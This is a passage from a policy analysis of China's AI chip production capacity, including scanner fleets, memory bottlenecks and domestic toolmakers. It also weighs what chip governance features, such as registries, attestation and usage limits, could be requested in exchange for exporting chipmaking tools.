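In the middle case, one scanner could provide enough exposures for 1.5 million accelerators a year, about as many as the total number of AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Reaching that number would also require all the other tools for 4,000 wafers a month and enough memory for every chip, so it is an upper limit on what one scanner could add.

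### The scanners China already has

There is no official count of immersion scanners in China. The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein estimates in *Lithography War* (2026) that 350 are in operation. The 90 that China bought in 2024 would be about a quarter of that fleet if all of them are running.

China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales, by number of machines, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. China's orders for the 1980i nearly tripled in 2024, while its orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero because of Dutch restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that China's share of ASML's total sales has since fallen, from 33 percent across 2025 to about 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

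Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes with these scanners vary by a factor of three. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a February Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

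Part of the gap may be the difference between a line's capacity and its actual production. An estimate by the bank UBS gives some support to the lower figure. It put China's capacity at 22/28nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, and only some of that would be 7nm. A second producer, Hua Hong, is also starting up. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that it should reach several thousand 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong on government orders.

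Even at the highest of these estimates, processing 60,000 wafers a month would take only about 15 scanners in the middle case and 27 in the low case, less than a tenth of the estimated fleet.

The rest of the scanners are used for other chips. China makes large numbers of 28nm chips, which need some immersion exposures, and its largest memory maker, CXMT, uses multipatterning. Tom's Hardware projects that CXMT will process 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If each wafer took 20 immersion exposures, which is a guess, CXMT would need about 50 scanners. But Beijing has previously told companies to prioritize AI chips, and it could move a dozen scanners from other work with a modest loss of other output. If it would move them anyway, a dozen more scanners from ASML would mainly add to China's output of memory and older chips.

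### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

To judge what new tools would add, a government needs an estimate of how many AI chips China makes without them. Estimates for 2025 vary widely. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that US government sources put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI's later estimate is 800,000.

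Dies from TSMC explain much of the difference. Huawei used other Chinese companies, including the chip designer Sophgo, to order Ascend dies that TSMC was not allowed to make for it. CSIS counted more than 2 million of these dies, and Patel and colleagues counted more than 2.9 million. Each 910C needs two, so at a packaging yield of 75 percent the stock was enough for between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. These chips belong in a count of everything Huawei ships, but not in an estimate of what Chinese fabs can make. Patel and colleagues still think 200,000 is far too low for SMIC alone, because a small share of SMIC's wafers would be enough to exceed it.

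The forecasts for 2026 differ because of memory. Patel and colleagues expected China's own high-bandwidth memory to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches a target reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. Yet Epoch AI attributes only 240,000 of them to Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
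|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory similar to that in phones, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The two forecasts nearly agree on how many AI chips China can make with its own high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's total is higher because Huawei found a use for slower memory and still had some foreign memory in stock, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. The source of the smuggling estimate describes it as highly speculative.

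Counting chips also overstates Huawei's strength. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022. That is less than 4 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

The 1.07 million Ascend 950s are the useful baseline for an offer of chipmaking tools, since SMIC should make most of their logic dies. The chips would need about 2,700 wafers a month in the middle case and 4,400 in the low case.

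### What limits output now

Making high-bandwidth memory takes memory wafers, tools for the vertical connections, and a stacking process that doesn't ruin too many good dies. CXMT has the wafers, but in September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that it had not yet installed the tools to convert ordinary memory lines to high-bandwidth memory. Using SemiAnalysis forecasts, Epoch AI estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. A new line also wastes many of its early wafers.

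Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both call high-bandwidth memory the bottleneck, but their conclusions are not independent, because one uses the other's figures. Patel and colleagues provide separate evidence from the 2025 trade talks, in which Chinese officials asked Washington to relax controls on this memory but did not ask for lithography tools.

This conclusion also holds under pessimistic assumptions about SMIC. If China makes only 20,000 advanced wafers a month and Huawei's phones get priority, 30 million phone processors a year would use roughly 8,000 wafers a month, at about 140mm² each and a 70 percent yield. That would leave 12,000 wafers a month for AI chips and everything else, of which Huawei's Ascend 950s would need 4,400 in the low case. Cambricon and other Chinese designers also want some of those wafers, but their chips need memory too.

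Using slower memory would partly get around the shortage. Epoch AI explains that the 950PR is designed for processing the user's input, which depends less on fast memory than generating the answer does. Huawei could make more of these chips, and the supply of logic dies would then limit output sooner. But ordinary memory is scarce too. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices rose by more than 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and it thinks a lack of scanners limits CXMT's expansion. A scanner sold to CXMT might therefore increase AI chip output more than one sold to SMIC.

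It is much harder to say whether etch, deposition or inspection tools are scarce at the advanced fabs, because nobody seems to have published a count of them. They probably limit SMIC more than scanners do, because American companies can't sell any tools to its advanced lines, while SMIC can draw on a large national fleet of scanners. Inspection tools could have a large effect by raising yield. If the yield of Ascend 950 dies rose from 38 to 57 percent, a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month would produce half again as many good dies, the same gain as processing another 10,000 wafers a month. But as long as memory is short, Huawei would mostly use the improvement to free wafers for other chips.

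In September 2026, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. It also announced that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### How the answer changes when another limit lifts

A finished accelerator needs both logic dies and memory, so whichever runs out first limits output. The next table applies the middle case to Ascend 950s, on the assumptions that 5,000 of China's advanced wafers a month now go to Huawei's AI chips and that there is enough memory for 1.07 million chips a year.

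| Change | Logic dies would allow | Memory would allow | Finished chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Ten more scanners, plus all the other tools needed to use them | 17.4 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Twice as much memory | 2.0 million | 2.1 million | 2.0 million |
| Unlimited memory, and 10,000 wafers a month instead of 5,000 | 3.9 million | No limit | 3.9 million |
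| Unlimited memory and ten more scanners, plus all the other tools | 17.4 million | No limit | 17.4 million |

Ten scanners add nothing in the second row and more than 15 million chips in the last. The last row is an extreme case, because ten scanners could produce about 40,000 7nm wafers a month, twice what Nikkei's sources thought the whole country was making. China would run short of etch, deposition and inspection tools, and of fabs to put them in, long before it reached that output. In a similar comparison for 2026, Patel and colleagues found that Huawei could make 300,000 910Cs with the memory they expected it to have, or more than 5 million if memory were not a limit.

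Selling China the tools for making memory stacks would be the fastest way to raise its AI chip output now. If the tools doubled China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 240,000 more 950DTs a year, and their logic dies would take only about 600 wafers a month. An American licence for such tools might not double the supply, since Japanese suppliers already sell CXMT equipment for making the vertical connections in the stacks. But it would probably add more AI chips than a licence for 1980i scanners.

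More scanners for SMIC would do fairly little harm today, while memory is short, but a scanner is likely to last much longer than the shortage. This weakens the case for selling the tools without conditions. On Epoch AI's figures, CXMT's high-bandwidth memory reaches 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for China, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. If each die had the same computing power as the 950's, that would take 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month, which is about the total advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027.

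Each Huawei chip is also likely to need more silicon. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, and Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

Chinese plans go well beyond this. According to TrendForce, some of Nikkei's sources described a goal of adding another 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. Reaching it would take about 125 more scanners in the middle case and 225 in the low case, while ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners a year worldwide. An offer of scanners should therefore be judged by the chips they would add in 2029 or 2030, when scanners could be scarce. The chips they could add then are also the best reason to deny China the scanners. McGuire expects the machines that China has already bought to form the core of its AI chip production, and more machines would raise the limit on how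 much it could produce.

### More 7nm-class chips, or better ones

The calculation so far covers how many chips China could make with its existing process. Newer tools might also help it make better chips, but process labels can be misleading. SMIC's most advanced process in production is N+3. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above that of TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7nm process. They place N+3 in the 7nm class, as does Lee (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

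Huawei's chips match N6 for density but are still inefficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Apple's better designs account for some of that difference.

Sources disagree on whether N+3 suits AI chips. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged that the process works for phone processors but that its yields would be too low on the much larger dies used in data centres. According to Epoch AI, however, both the Ascend 950 and the 960 use it. Huawei's switch to 400mm² dies may reconcile the two views. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered whether smaller dies and advanced packaging could make up for the weaker process.

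SMIC does not yet have a true 5nm-class process, N+4. An engineer quoted in Xataka On's *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* put SMIC's 5nm yield below 30 percent, but that figure may be for the process that Ahmad and Wagner now class as 7nm. They treat N+4 as theoretical and estimate that it could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, comparable to TSMC's 5nm process. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip made on N+4, the 970, in late 2028.

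N+4 would do little to increase production volume. Ahmad and Wagner think its first two metal layers would probably both need quadruple patterning, whereas double patterning is enough today. If the whole process took 42 exposures instead of 35, a scanner would support 3,300 wafers a month instead of 3,960. Each wafer would hold about a fifth more transistors, so the number of transistors per scanner would hardly change, and it would fall if yields were worse. China would instead gain chips that use less power and fit more computing into each package.

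For N+4, a 2000i scanner or a better inspection tool matters more than another 1980i because the process leaves less room for overlay error. Selling SMIC a few 2000i scanners could therefore help it make 5nm-class chips sooner without adding much to the number of AI chips China makes.

Huawei is also developing a method called LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another and doesn't depend on finer printing. It plans to use the method in an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030. Epoch AI finds that most of the bonding and polishing machines for two-layer stacks fall outside export controls, so China can already buy them.

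## What the offer is worth to Beijing as China builds its own tools

Foreign tools are worth less to Beijing the sooner Chinese ones can replace them. In late 2026, Chinese etch and deposition tools are displacing foreign machines in large numbers, Chinese inspection tools lag well behind, and the first Chinese immersion scanners have only just reached fabs. The items in an offer will therefore lose value at different rates. Beijing also has a political reason to value all of them less, since foreign governments could stop the supply.

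### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Estimates of how much equipment Chinese fabs buy at home range from about a fifth to a third, mostly because some measure spending and others count machines. The Korean newspaper ETNews, in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026), cites a Chinese research firm's finding that domestic machines made up about 23 percent of spending on new tools but 35 percent of the tools installed. The share of tools installed was about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The share of spending is probably lower because Chinese machines are cheaper and almost none of them are scanners, the most expensive tools in a fab.

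China has made the most progress in etch tools. The research firm MIR, cited in Ifeng's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), found that Chinese suppliers' share of etch purchases in China rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 37 percent in 2025. The leading Chinese suppliers, NAURA and AMEC, each had about 5 percent of the world market for dry etch tools in 2024, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a December 2025 report carried in Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), Reuters said that NAURA's etch tools had recently come into use on 14nm chips and that NAURA was testing them on one of SMIC's 7nm lines. If the tools pass, SMIC South will have much less reason to want the Lam Research machines that American rules deny it.

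Chinese firms raised their share of the world market for deposition tools from 2 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2024. Their share reached 9.8 percent in 2025, according to CSET's update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026). NAURA and Piotech account for most of the gain. But Chinese firms had less than 1 percent of the 2024 market for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Fabs often use this method for the thin films in self-aligned patterning, so ChinaTalk's view that Chinese deposition tools are near the level advanced chips require may not hold for some steps.

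Chinese suppliers are weaker in inspection and metrology tools. Ifeng reports a Chinese industry association's estimate that they met less than 25 percent of demand for these tools in early 2026. That figure includes simple tools for old fabs, so the share on advanced lines is probably much lower. Yole Group, a market research firm, also lists inspection among the categories where China depends most on foreign suppliers.

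Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography, where they had 0.2 percent of the world market in 2025 by Dohmen and Feldgoise's count. For years the only Chinese maker of note was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which had about 4 percent of the market for one older type of machine. Two newer companies have since grown out of it. AMIES, which separated from SMEE in February 2025, sells steppers and aims to deliver 100 lithography machines this year, according to the Serbian report *Kineski AMIES ubrzava razvoj litografskih mašina* (2026). The other, Shanghai Aishengna, makes immersion scanners. It took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei's toolmaking partner SiCarrier.

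Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders, no website and registered capital of seven billion yuan, or about $1 billion. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026), another Reuters report, the company planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. By the end of July it had delivered the first five, and fabs had begun testing them for 28nm production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Reuters' source said the machine was still far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said a handful of machines is little proof of overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

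A scanner good enough for 28nm chips could still help China make more AI chips. Fabs could use Chinese scanners for older chips and move the ASML machines now doing that work to 7nm lines. Advanced production needs only a small part of China's scanner fleet, so Aishengna would not have to replace many machines to increase AI chip output. But the fabs would still need foreign chemicals. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers have under 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use.

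Forecasts of when Chinese scanners will be competitive differ by about a decade. Beijing's 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (Allen 2024). Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030 (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, *Global Times*). The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein thinks 2030 is too early for China to make the immersion scanners it is barred from buying. Tom's Hardware gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7nm. Some of these dates are compatible, because a machine could take over 28nm work years before it matched the overlay of ASML's 2000i.

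China is further from making its own EUV scanners. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that was years from production. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compared China's progress to ASML's in that year. Chipmakers began volume production with ASML's EUV machines only around 2019, about 15 years later, though China may need less time because it already knows the method works.

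*China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue in the first half of 2026, by 14 to 49 percent, but their gross margins mostly didn't improve. Toolmakers have plenty of orders, but slow deliveries of components could delay the work (Li, 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*). Because components are scarce, the American parts Washington withholds from these firms might be worth more to Beijing now than their small effect on this year's chip output suggests.

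### The sourcing rule and the orders from ASML

Beijing has reportedly told chipmakers to buy Chinese tools even where foreign ones are available. According to Reuters, companies that want state approval to build or expand a fab must show through their procurement tenders that at least half of the new equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published the rule. Officials usually reject plans that fall short, but make allowances when supplies are tight. One source said the eventual aim was 100 percent. The flash memory maker YMTC has set a target of 70 percent but still depends on foreign tools for its advanced products, according to Li's *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (2026).

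The rule leaves room for an offer of ASML scanners but takes sales of other tools from Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly 25 percent of world spending on chipmaking tools. If a Chinese fab had the same mix, it could buy all of its scanners abroad and still comply, as long as two-thirds of its other equipment was Chinese. With a 70 percent requirement, a fab that bought all of its scanners abroad could buy hardly any other foreign tools.

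Officials relax the rule for advanced production lines only because Chinese equipment isn't fully available for them. Beijing would therefore probably let SMIC South accept licensed American tools for now. As NAURA and Piotech qualify more machines for 7nm work, officials will have less reason to allow imports on those lines.

China is still buying heavily from ASML. The company's sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and China's share of its equipment sales rose from 14 to 23 percent, according to *阿斯麦称美国反华法案“是个糟糕的主意”* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese edition of *Global Times*. ASML expects that share to be about 20 percent for the full year and expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond. Chinese state-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, but Reuters valued them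 at only 850 million yuan, or roughly $120 million. That is less than the price of two ASML immersion scanners, at the roughly $70 million each implied by @lithos_graphein's estimate for the fleet.

These purchases show that Beijing still wants foreign scanners, but they may also reduce what it would concede to get more, because China won't need to bargain later for scanners and spare laser parts it has already stored. Allen thinks Chinese fabs bought early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, predicted lower Chinese orders because customers were struggling to absorb the equipment and spare parts they had already bought. Some machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

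### Whether foreign supply slows Chinese toolmakers

Some people who favour selling tools to China argue that the sales keep competing Chinese toolmakers weak. If they are right, the exchange would have a second benefit for the exporting governments, and Beijing would have another reason to refuse it.

ASML makes this argument by warning about what a ban would do. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. He also said the bill could lead Chinese companies to illegally copy Western technology sooner, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has compared a cut-off to leaving someone in a desert without food and asking how long they would take to make their own, Global Times reported. ASML has many sales at stake,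 so it would have reason to say this even if it were wrong.

Independent evidence supports part of ASML's case. A former NAURA employee told Reuters that SMIC and other Chinese fabs preferred American equipment and gave domestic firms little chance until the 2023 restrictions left the fabs no choice. Toolmakers improve their machines by running them in a working fab, where engineers can find faults that don't show up in a laboratory. A ban can therefore help a Chinese toolmaker by giving it customers, even if the state was already funding it.

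@lithos_graphein argues that this makes it essential to keep selling scanners. He says Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced fabs, and that a new Chinese company would find it even harder as long as fabs could buy from ASML. Each scanner distorts its patterns slightly, and engineers adjust the rest of the process to suit the machines they have, so switching suppliers is risky even when the new machine is good. He thinks supplying some scanners would keep Chinese competitors out forever, while a servicing ban would give Aishengna a fleet of scanners to maintain and study.

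More ASML scanners might delay a good Chinese scanner, but "forever" is probably too strong. Nikon's difficulty was with commercial fabs that could choose freely, whereas Beijing can tell SMIC to choose a Chinese machine. Aishengna also found fabs to test its first scanners while ASML was still selling in China. The argument is stronger for the step after testing, because a fab with enough ASML machines could keep the Chinese ones on undemanding layers for years. That would slow the improvements Aishengna needs for 7nm work.

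Foreign supply can also help Chinese toolmakers. Before October 2022, foreign equipment companies could legally sell them critical components and expert advice, and sources told Allen that some did contract research with Chinese chipmakers. Imported scanners help makers of other tools because NAURA, for example, can test its 7nm etch tools only on a line that already makes 7nm chips. An essay in American Affairs described continued access to Western DUV scanners as a bridge to production without Western equipment. Offering scanners could therefore hold back Aishengna while helping NAURA.

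Opponents of looser controls reply that Beijing will fund substitutes no matter what foreigners sell. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, describes a policy of using foreign technology while investing in replacements, and argues that a pause in restrictions doesn't change that policy because Beijing knows Washington can end the pause. Allen points out that China made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in 2006 and set targets for toolmakers in 2015, before the recent controls. He compares selling China tools to selling it nuclear submarines, which it would buy and study while continuing to build its own.

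The reply is convincing about funding but less so about customers. Beijing's subsidies barely depend on what ASML may sell, but fabs' willingness to try a Chinese machine clearly has depended on what else they could buy. The sourcing rule now weakens that link too, because officials can require fabs to use domestic tools they would not have chosen. An offer is therefore probably too late to slow Chinese etch and deposition companies much. It might still slow the development of a Chinese scanner, but that benefit is too uncertain to justify supplying scanners without getting something else in return.

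### What the market data can show

Allen compared research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers before and after October 2022, when Washington greatly expanded its export controls. Spending grew very quickly in both periods, and its growth rate fell somewhat after 2021, which doesn't fit a simple explanation in which the controls caused a boom.

The slower growth doesn't show that the controls held Chinese firms back either. Allen writes that the controls may have cut off foreign help, or that fabs may have stockpiled so much foreign equipment that they temporarily needed fewer Chinese machines. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also omit SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking businesses, which don't publish accounts, and include NAURA's work for battery and solar companies.

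In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in the same month, arguing that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because China can move away from American tools without becoming more self-reliant. A fab does this when it replaces an Applied Materials machine with one from Tokyo Electron. China's purchases from third countries therefore support Reinsch and colleagues' point but are not evidence about Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA.

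Later figures show faster substitution. MIR found that Chinese toolmakers' share of spending on wafer-processing tools in China rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025. But the same period brought new controls, large subsidies, the sourcing rule and a rapid expansion of Chinese fabs, and nobody can observe how the share would have changed without the controls. CSET says its own market-share figures rely on self-reported company revenue and do not record where each machine went. It also describes them as a lagging indicator that cannot measure a particular firm's technical ability.

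Japanese sales are more revealing, because Japan still lets its companies sell China many tools that American firms cannot. Ifeng, citing *Nikkei*, reports that Tokyo Electron and two other Japanese makers of wafer-processing tools together sold 20 percent less to China in the year to March 2026 than the year before. China's total equipment market was almost unchanged in 2025, at about $49 billion. Some of the fall may be due to earlier stockpiling, but it suggests that Chinese buyers are now replacing foreign tools they could still have bought, so an export licence for these tools no longer guarantees a sale.

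### Why Beijing might refuse

Nobody has formally proposed the exchange, so Chinese officials have not responded to it. The closest test is the H200, the Nvidia chip that Washington agreed to license for China. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. President Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan scholars also blame American conditions, including a payment to the US government and a requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which they say raised fears of tampering and backdoors.

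Those fears would apply even more strongly to governance features. A function that can identify, locate or limit a chip looks much like a backdoor, a hidden way into a device, to a government that didn't design it. The chips in the exchange would also be China's own, which Beijing promotes partly because foreigners cannot interfere with them. If an American company supplied the security processor or the secret keys, those chips would again depend on a foreign supplier. Beijing could more easily accept features that Chinese engineers designed, but the other governments would then need their own reasons to trust those features.

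The Fudan scholars also object to the conditions. They write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical computing infrastructure on supplies that it considers unstable or outside its control. On this view, servicing and spare parts, which suit the exporting governments best, are the least attractive things they could offer, because Beijing would see the power to cut them off as leverage over its chip industry.

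Beijing has grounds for this view. In April 2018 Washington cut the telecommunications company ZTE off from American chips, which Allen describes as a turning point for China's leaders. The following year YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, in a project that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. YMTC did this because it feared that it might become subject to significant American controls, although none applied to it at the time.

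Chinese scholars also doubt that the inspections would run in both directions. An earlier paper, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), discusses a draft American rule that would have required foreign buyers of AI chips to disclose their customers and admit American inspectors. It describes this as largely one-way transparency that would challenge the host country's sovereignty. The paper also suggests that Washington might prefer limited sales to a complete ban because a ban could speed up foreign substitutes, while controlled sales could keep competitors in a "long-term follower position". Readers in Beijing could easily see an offer of older immersion scanners the same way.

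Chinese commentary leaves room for some bargains. The May paper says that China seems willing to discuss AI safety and supply chain stability, and predicts phased technical talks on chips rather than one broad settlement. Tools are also a better offer than H200s, because an imported Nvidia chip competes with Huawei's chips, whereas an imported scanner helps SMIC make more of Huawei's. Beijing could accept imported scanners and still pursue self-reliance, provided that they didn't slow work on a domestic scanner.

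A small calculation shows how much distrust could reduce the value of servicing or parts. Suppose that each year there is a chance, p, that foreign governments stop the supply for reasons unrelated to any Chinese breach, and that a Chinese substitute will be ready in T years. The supply that Beijing can expect is:

expected years of supply = (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^T

| Chance of an unprovoked cut-off each year | Substitute ready in 5 years | Substitute ready in 10 years |
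|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 20 percent | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

If a Chinese substitute is ten years away, raising the annual risk of a cut-off from 5 to 20 percent halves the supply Beijing can expect from the offer. Expected supply would fall by less if the risk stayed at 5 percent and the substitute arrived five years sooner. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that credible protection against an arbitrary cut-off could be worth more to Beijing than a longer list of tools.

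### Which items lose value first

The table gives rough judgements, assuming the present controls stay in force and Chinese toolmakers keep improving at about their recent pace.

| Item | Value to Beijing in late 2026 | Likely value around 2030 | What could reduce it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| American etch and deposition tools | Moderate at 7nm fabs, low elsewhere | Low, except for a few specialised tools | NAURA and Piotech tools passing tests on 7nm lines |
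| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Moderate while deliveries limit production | Lower as Chinese suppliers improve | Components from other countries |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners | Moderate | Moderate or high if fab construction outpaces Aishengna | Chinese scanners taking over 28nm work |
| American inspection tools | High where yields are poor | Moderate | A capable Chinese rival to KLA |
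| NXT:2000i and later scanners | High | High | A Chinese scanner with similar overlay |
| Scanner parts and servicing | High if Beijing expects to lose them | High while ASML's machines remain in use | Stockpiles and independent repair |

American etch and deposition tools are already losing value to Beijing. Chinese alternatives exist, the sourcing rule favours them, and each year of production makes them better. Tools for making through-silicon vias may be an exception while China is short of high-bandwidth memory.

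The value of older scanners to Beijing could rise before it falls. If Aishengna makes five machines in 2026 and 20 in each of the next four years, it will have made 85 by the end of 2030. China's reported expansion goal would take about 125, even if Aishengna's machines were as fast as ASML's. Beijing could therefore still be short of scanners in 2030 even if the Chinese ones work, unless Aishengna expands well beyond its plan for 2027. By then, each extra scanner could also add more AI chips than it would today, so the exporting governments would be giving up more.

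Parts and servicing should keep their value longest. At 20 new machines a year, China would take more than 17 years to replace a fleet of 350, and it will want to keep the foreign scanners running in the meantime. But it may need less outside help to do so. NAURA has already developed replacements for a part that holds wafers in place inside Lam Research machines, after Lam could no longer service them. Making replacement lasers and lenses would be much harder, but it would reduce the value of ASML's support even if China never built a scanner as good as ASML's.

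## What to ask for in return and how to check it at the fab

The more an offer is worth to Beijing, the more the exporting governments can ask for in return. The smallest useful request is a registry of every AI chip China makes. A larger one would add attestation and location verification on each chip, and the largest would also add usage limits that the chip enforces.

| Request | What it would prove | What Huawei would have to do | What SMIC and the packaging plants would have to do | Readiness in late 2026 |
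|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | How many AI chips the declared fabs made and who received them | Number every chip and report every sale | Open their production records and admit inspectors | Ready, since it needs access and not new technology |
| Attestation and location verification | What software a chip runs and roughly where it is | Give each chip a secret key and make it answer location checks | Let outsiders watch the keys go in | Commercial versions exist, but not ones that would resist a state |
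| Enforceable usage limits | That a chip cannot exceed an agreed limit unless someone defeats its protection | Redesign the chip or add a security processor | Make the new circuits and seal them in with the chip | Designs exist, but secure products are probably years away |

### What each request involves

Even a basic registry would be valuable because it would provide a count of chips, and estimates of Huawei's capacity or output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. A registry would not show what the chips compute, but Aarne and Petrie regard one as necessary for most other checks. Inspectors need it to choose which chips to examine for tampering, to hold the right owner responsible for a violation, and to notice when someone is stockpiling chips that lack governance features.

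Location verification for exported chips is meant to show whether they have left the permitted country. Ascends can legally be anywhere in China, so the check would need to show whether they are in a declared data centre or a secret one. A reply within one millisecond shows only that a chip is within 150km of the server that contacted it, and there are many data centres within that distance of Beijing. To confirm the building, the governments would need a trusted server on the premises or visits by inspectors.

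Attestation is useful only if the owner can't steal the chip's key. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that good protection would take two to five years to develop. The estimate assumes the attacker is a capable state that works in secret and would face serious consequences if caught. Weaker protection might take only months. In 2025, more than a year after the estimate came out, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that chip designs vary widely, so a solution for Huawei's Ascends might not suit Cambricon's chips.

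Beijing would also worry about who designed the security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its own processor without the other noticing. In their example, this might raise the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent. Both processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps one country's enclosure inside the other's.

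Who has control matters more for usage limits. With a renewable licence, the issuer can shut down a Chinese data centre by refusing to renew the licence. A fixed rule, such as a cap on how many chips can work together at high speed, gives nobody that power and treats every owner alike, so Beijing would probably find it easier to accept. However, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months, and Beijing would want a veto over those updates.

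SMIC shouldn't need a new manufacturing process for any of these features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks built from standard circuit components, which existing fabs can make. Most of the work would be changes to the chip designs, which Huawei would have to make.

### Why the fab is a good place to check

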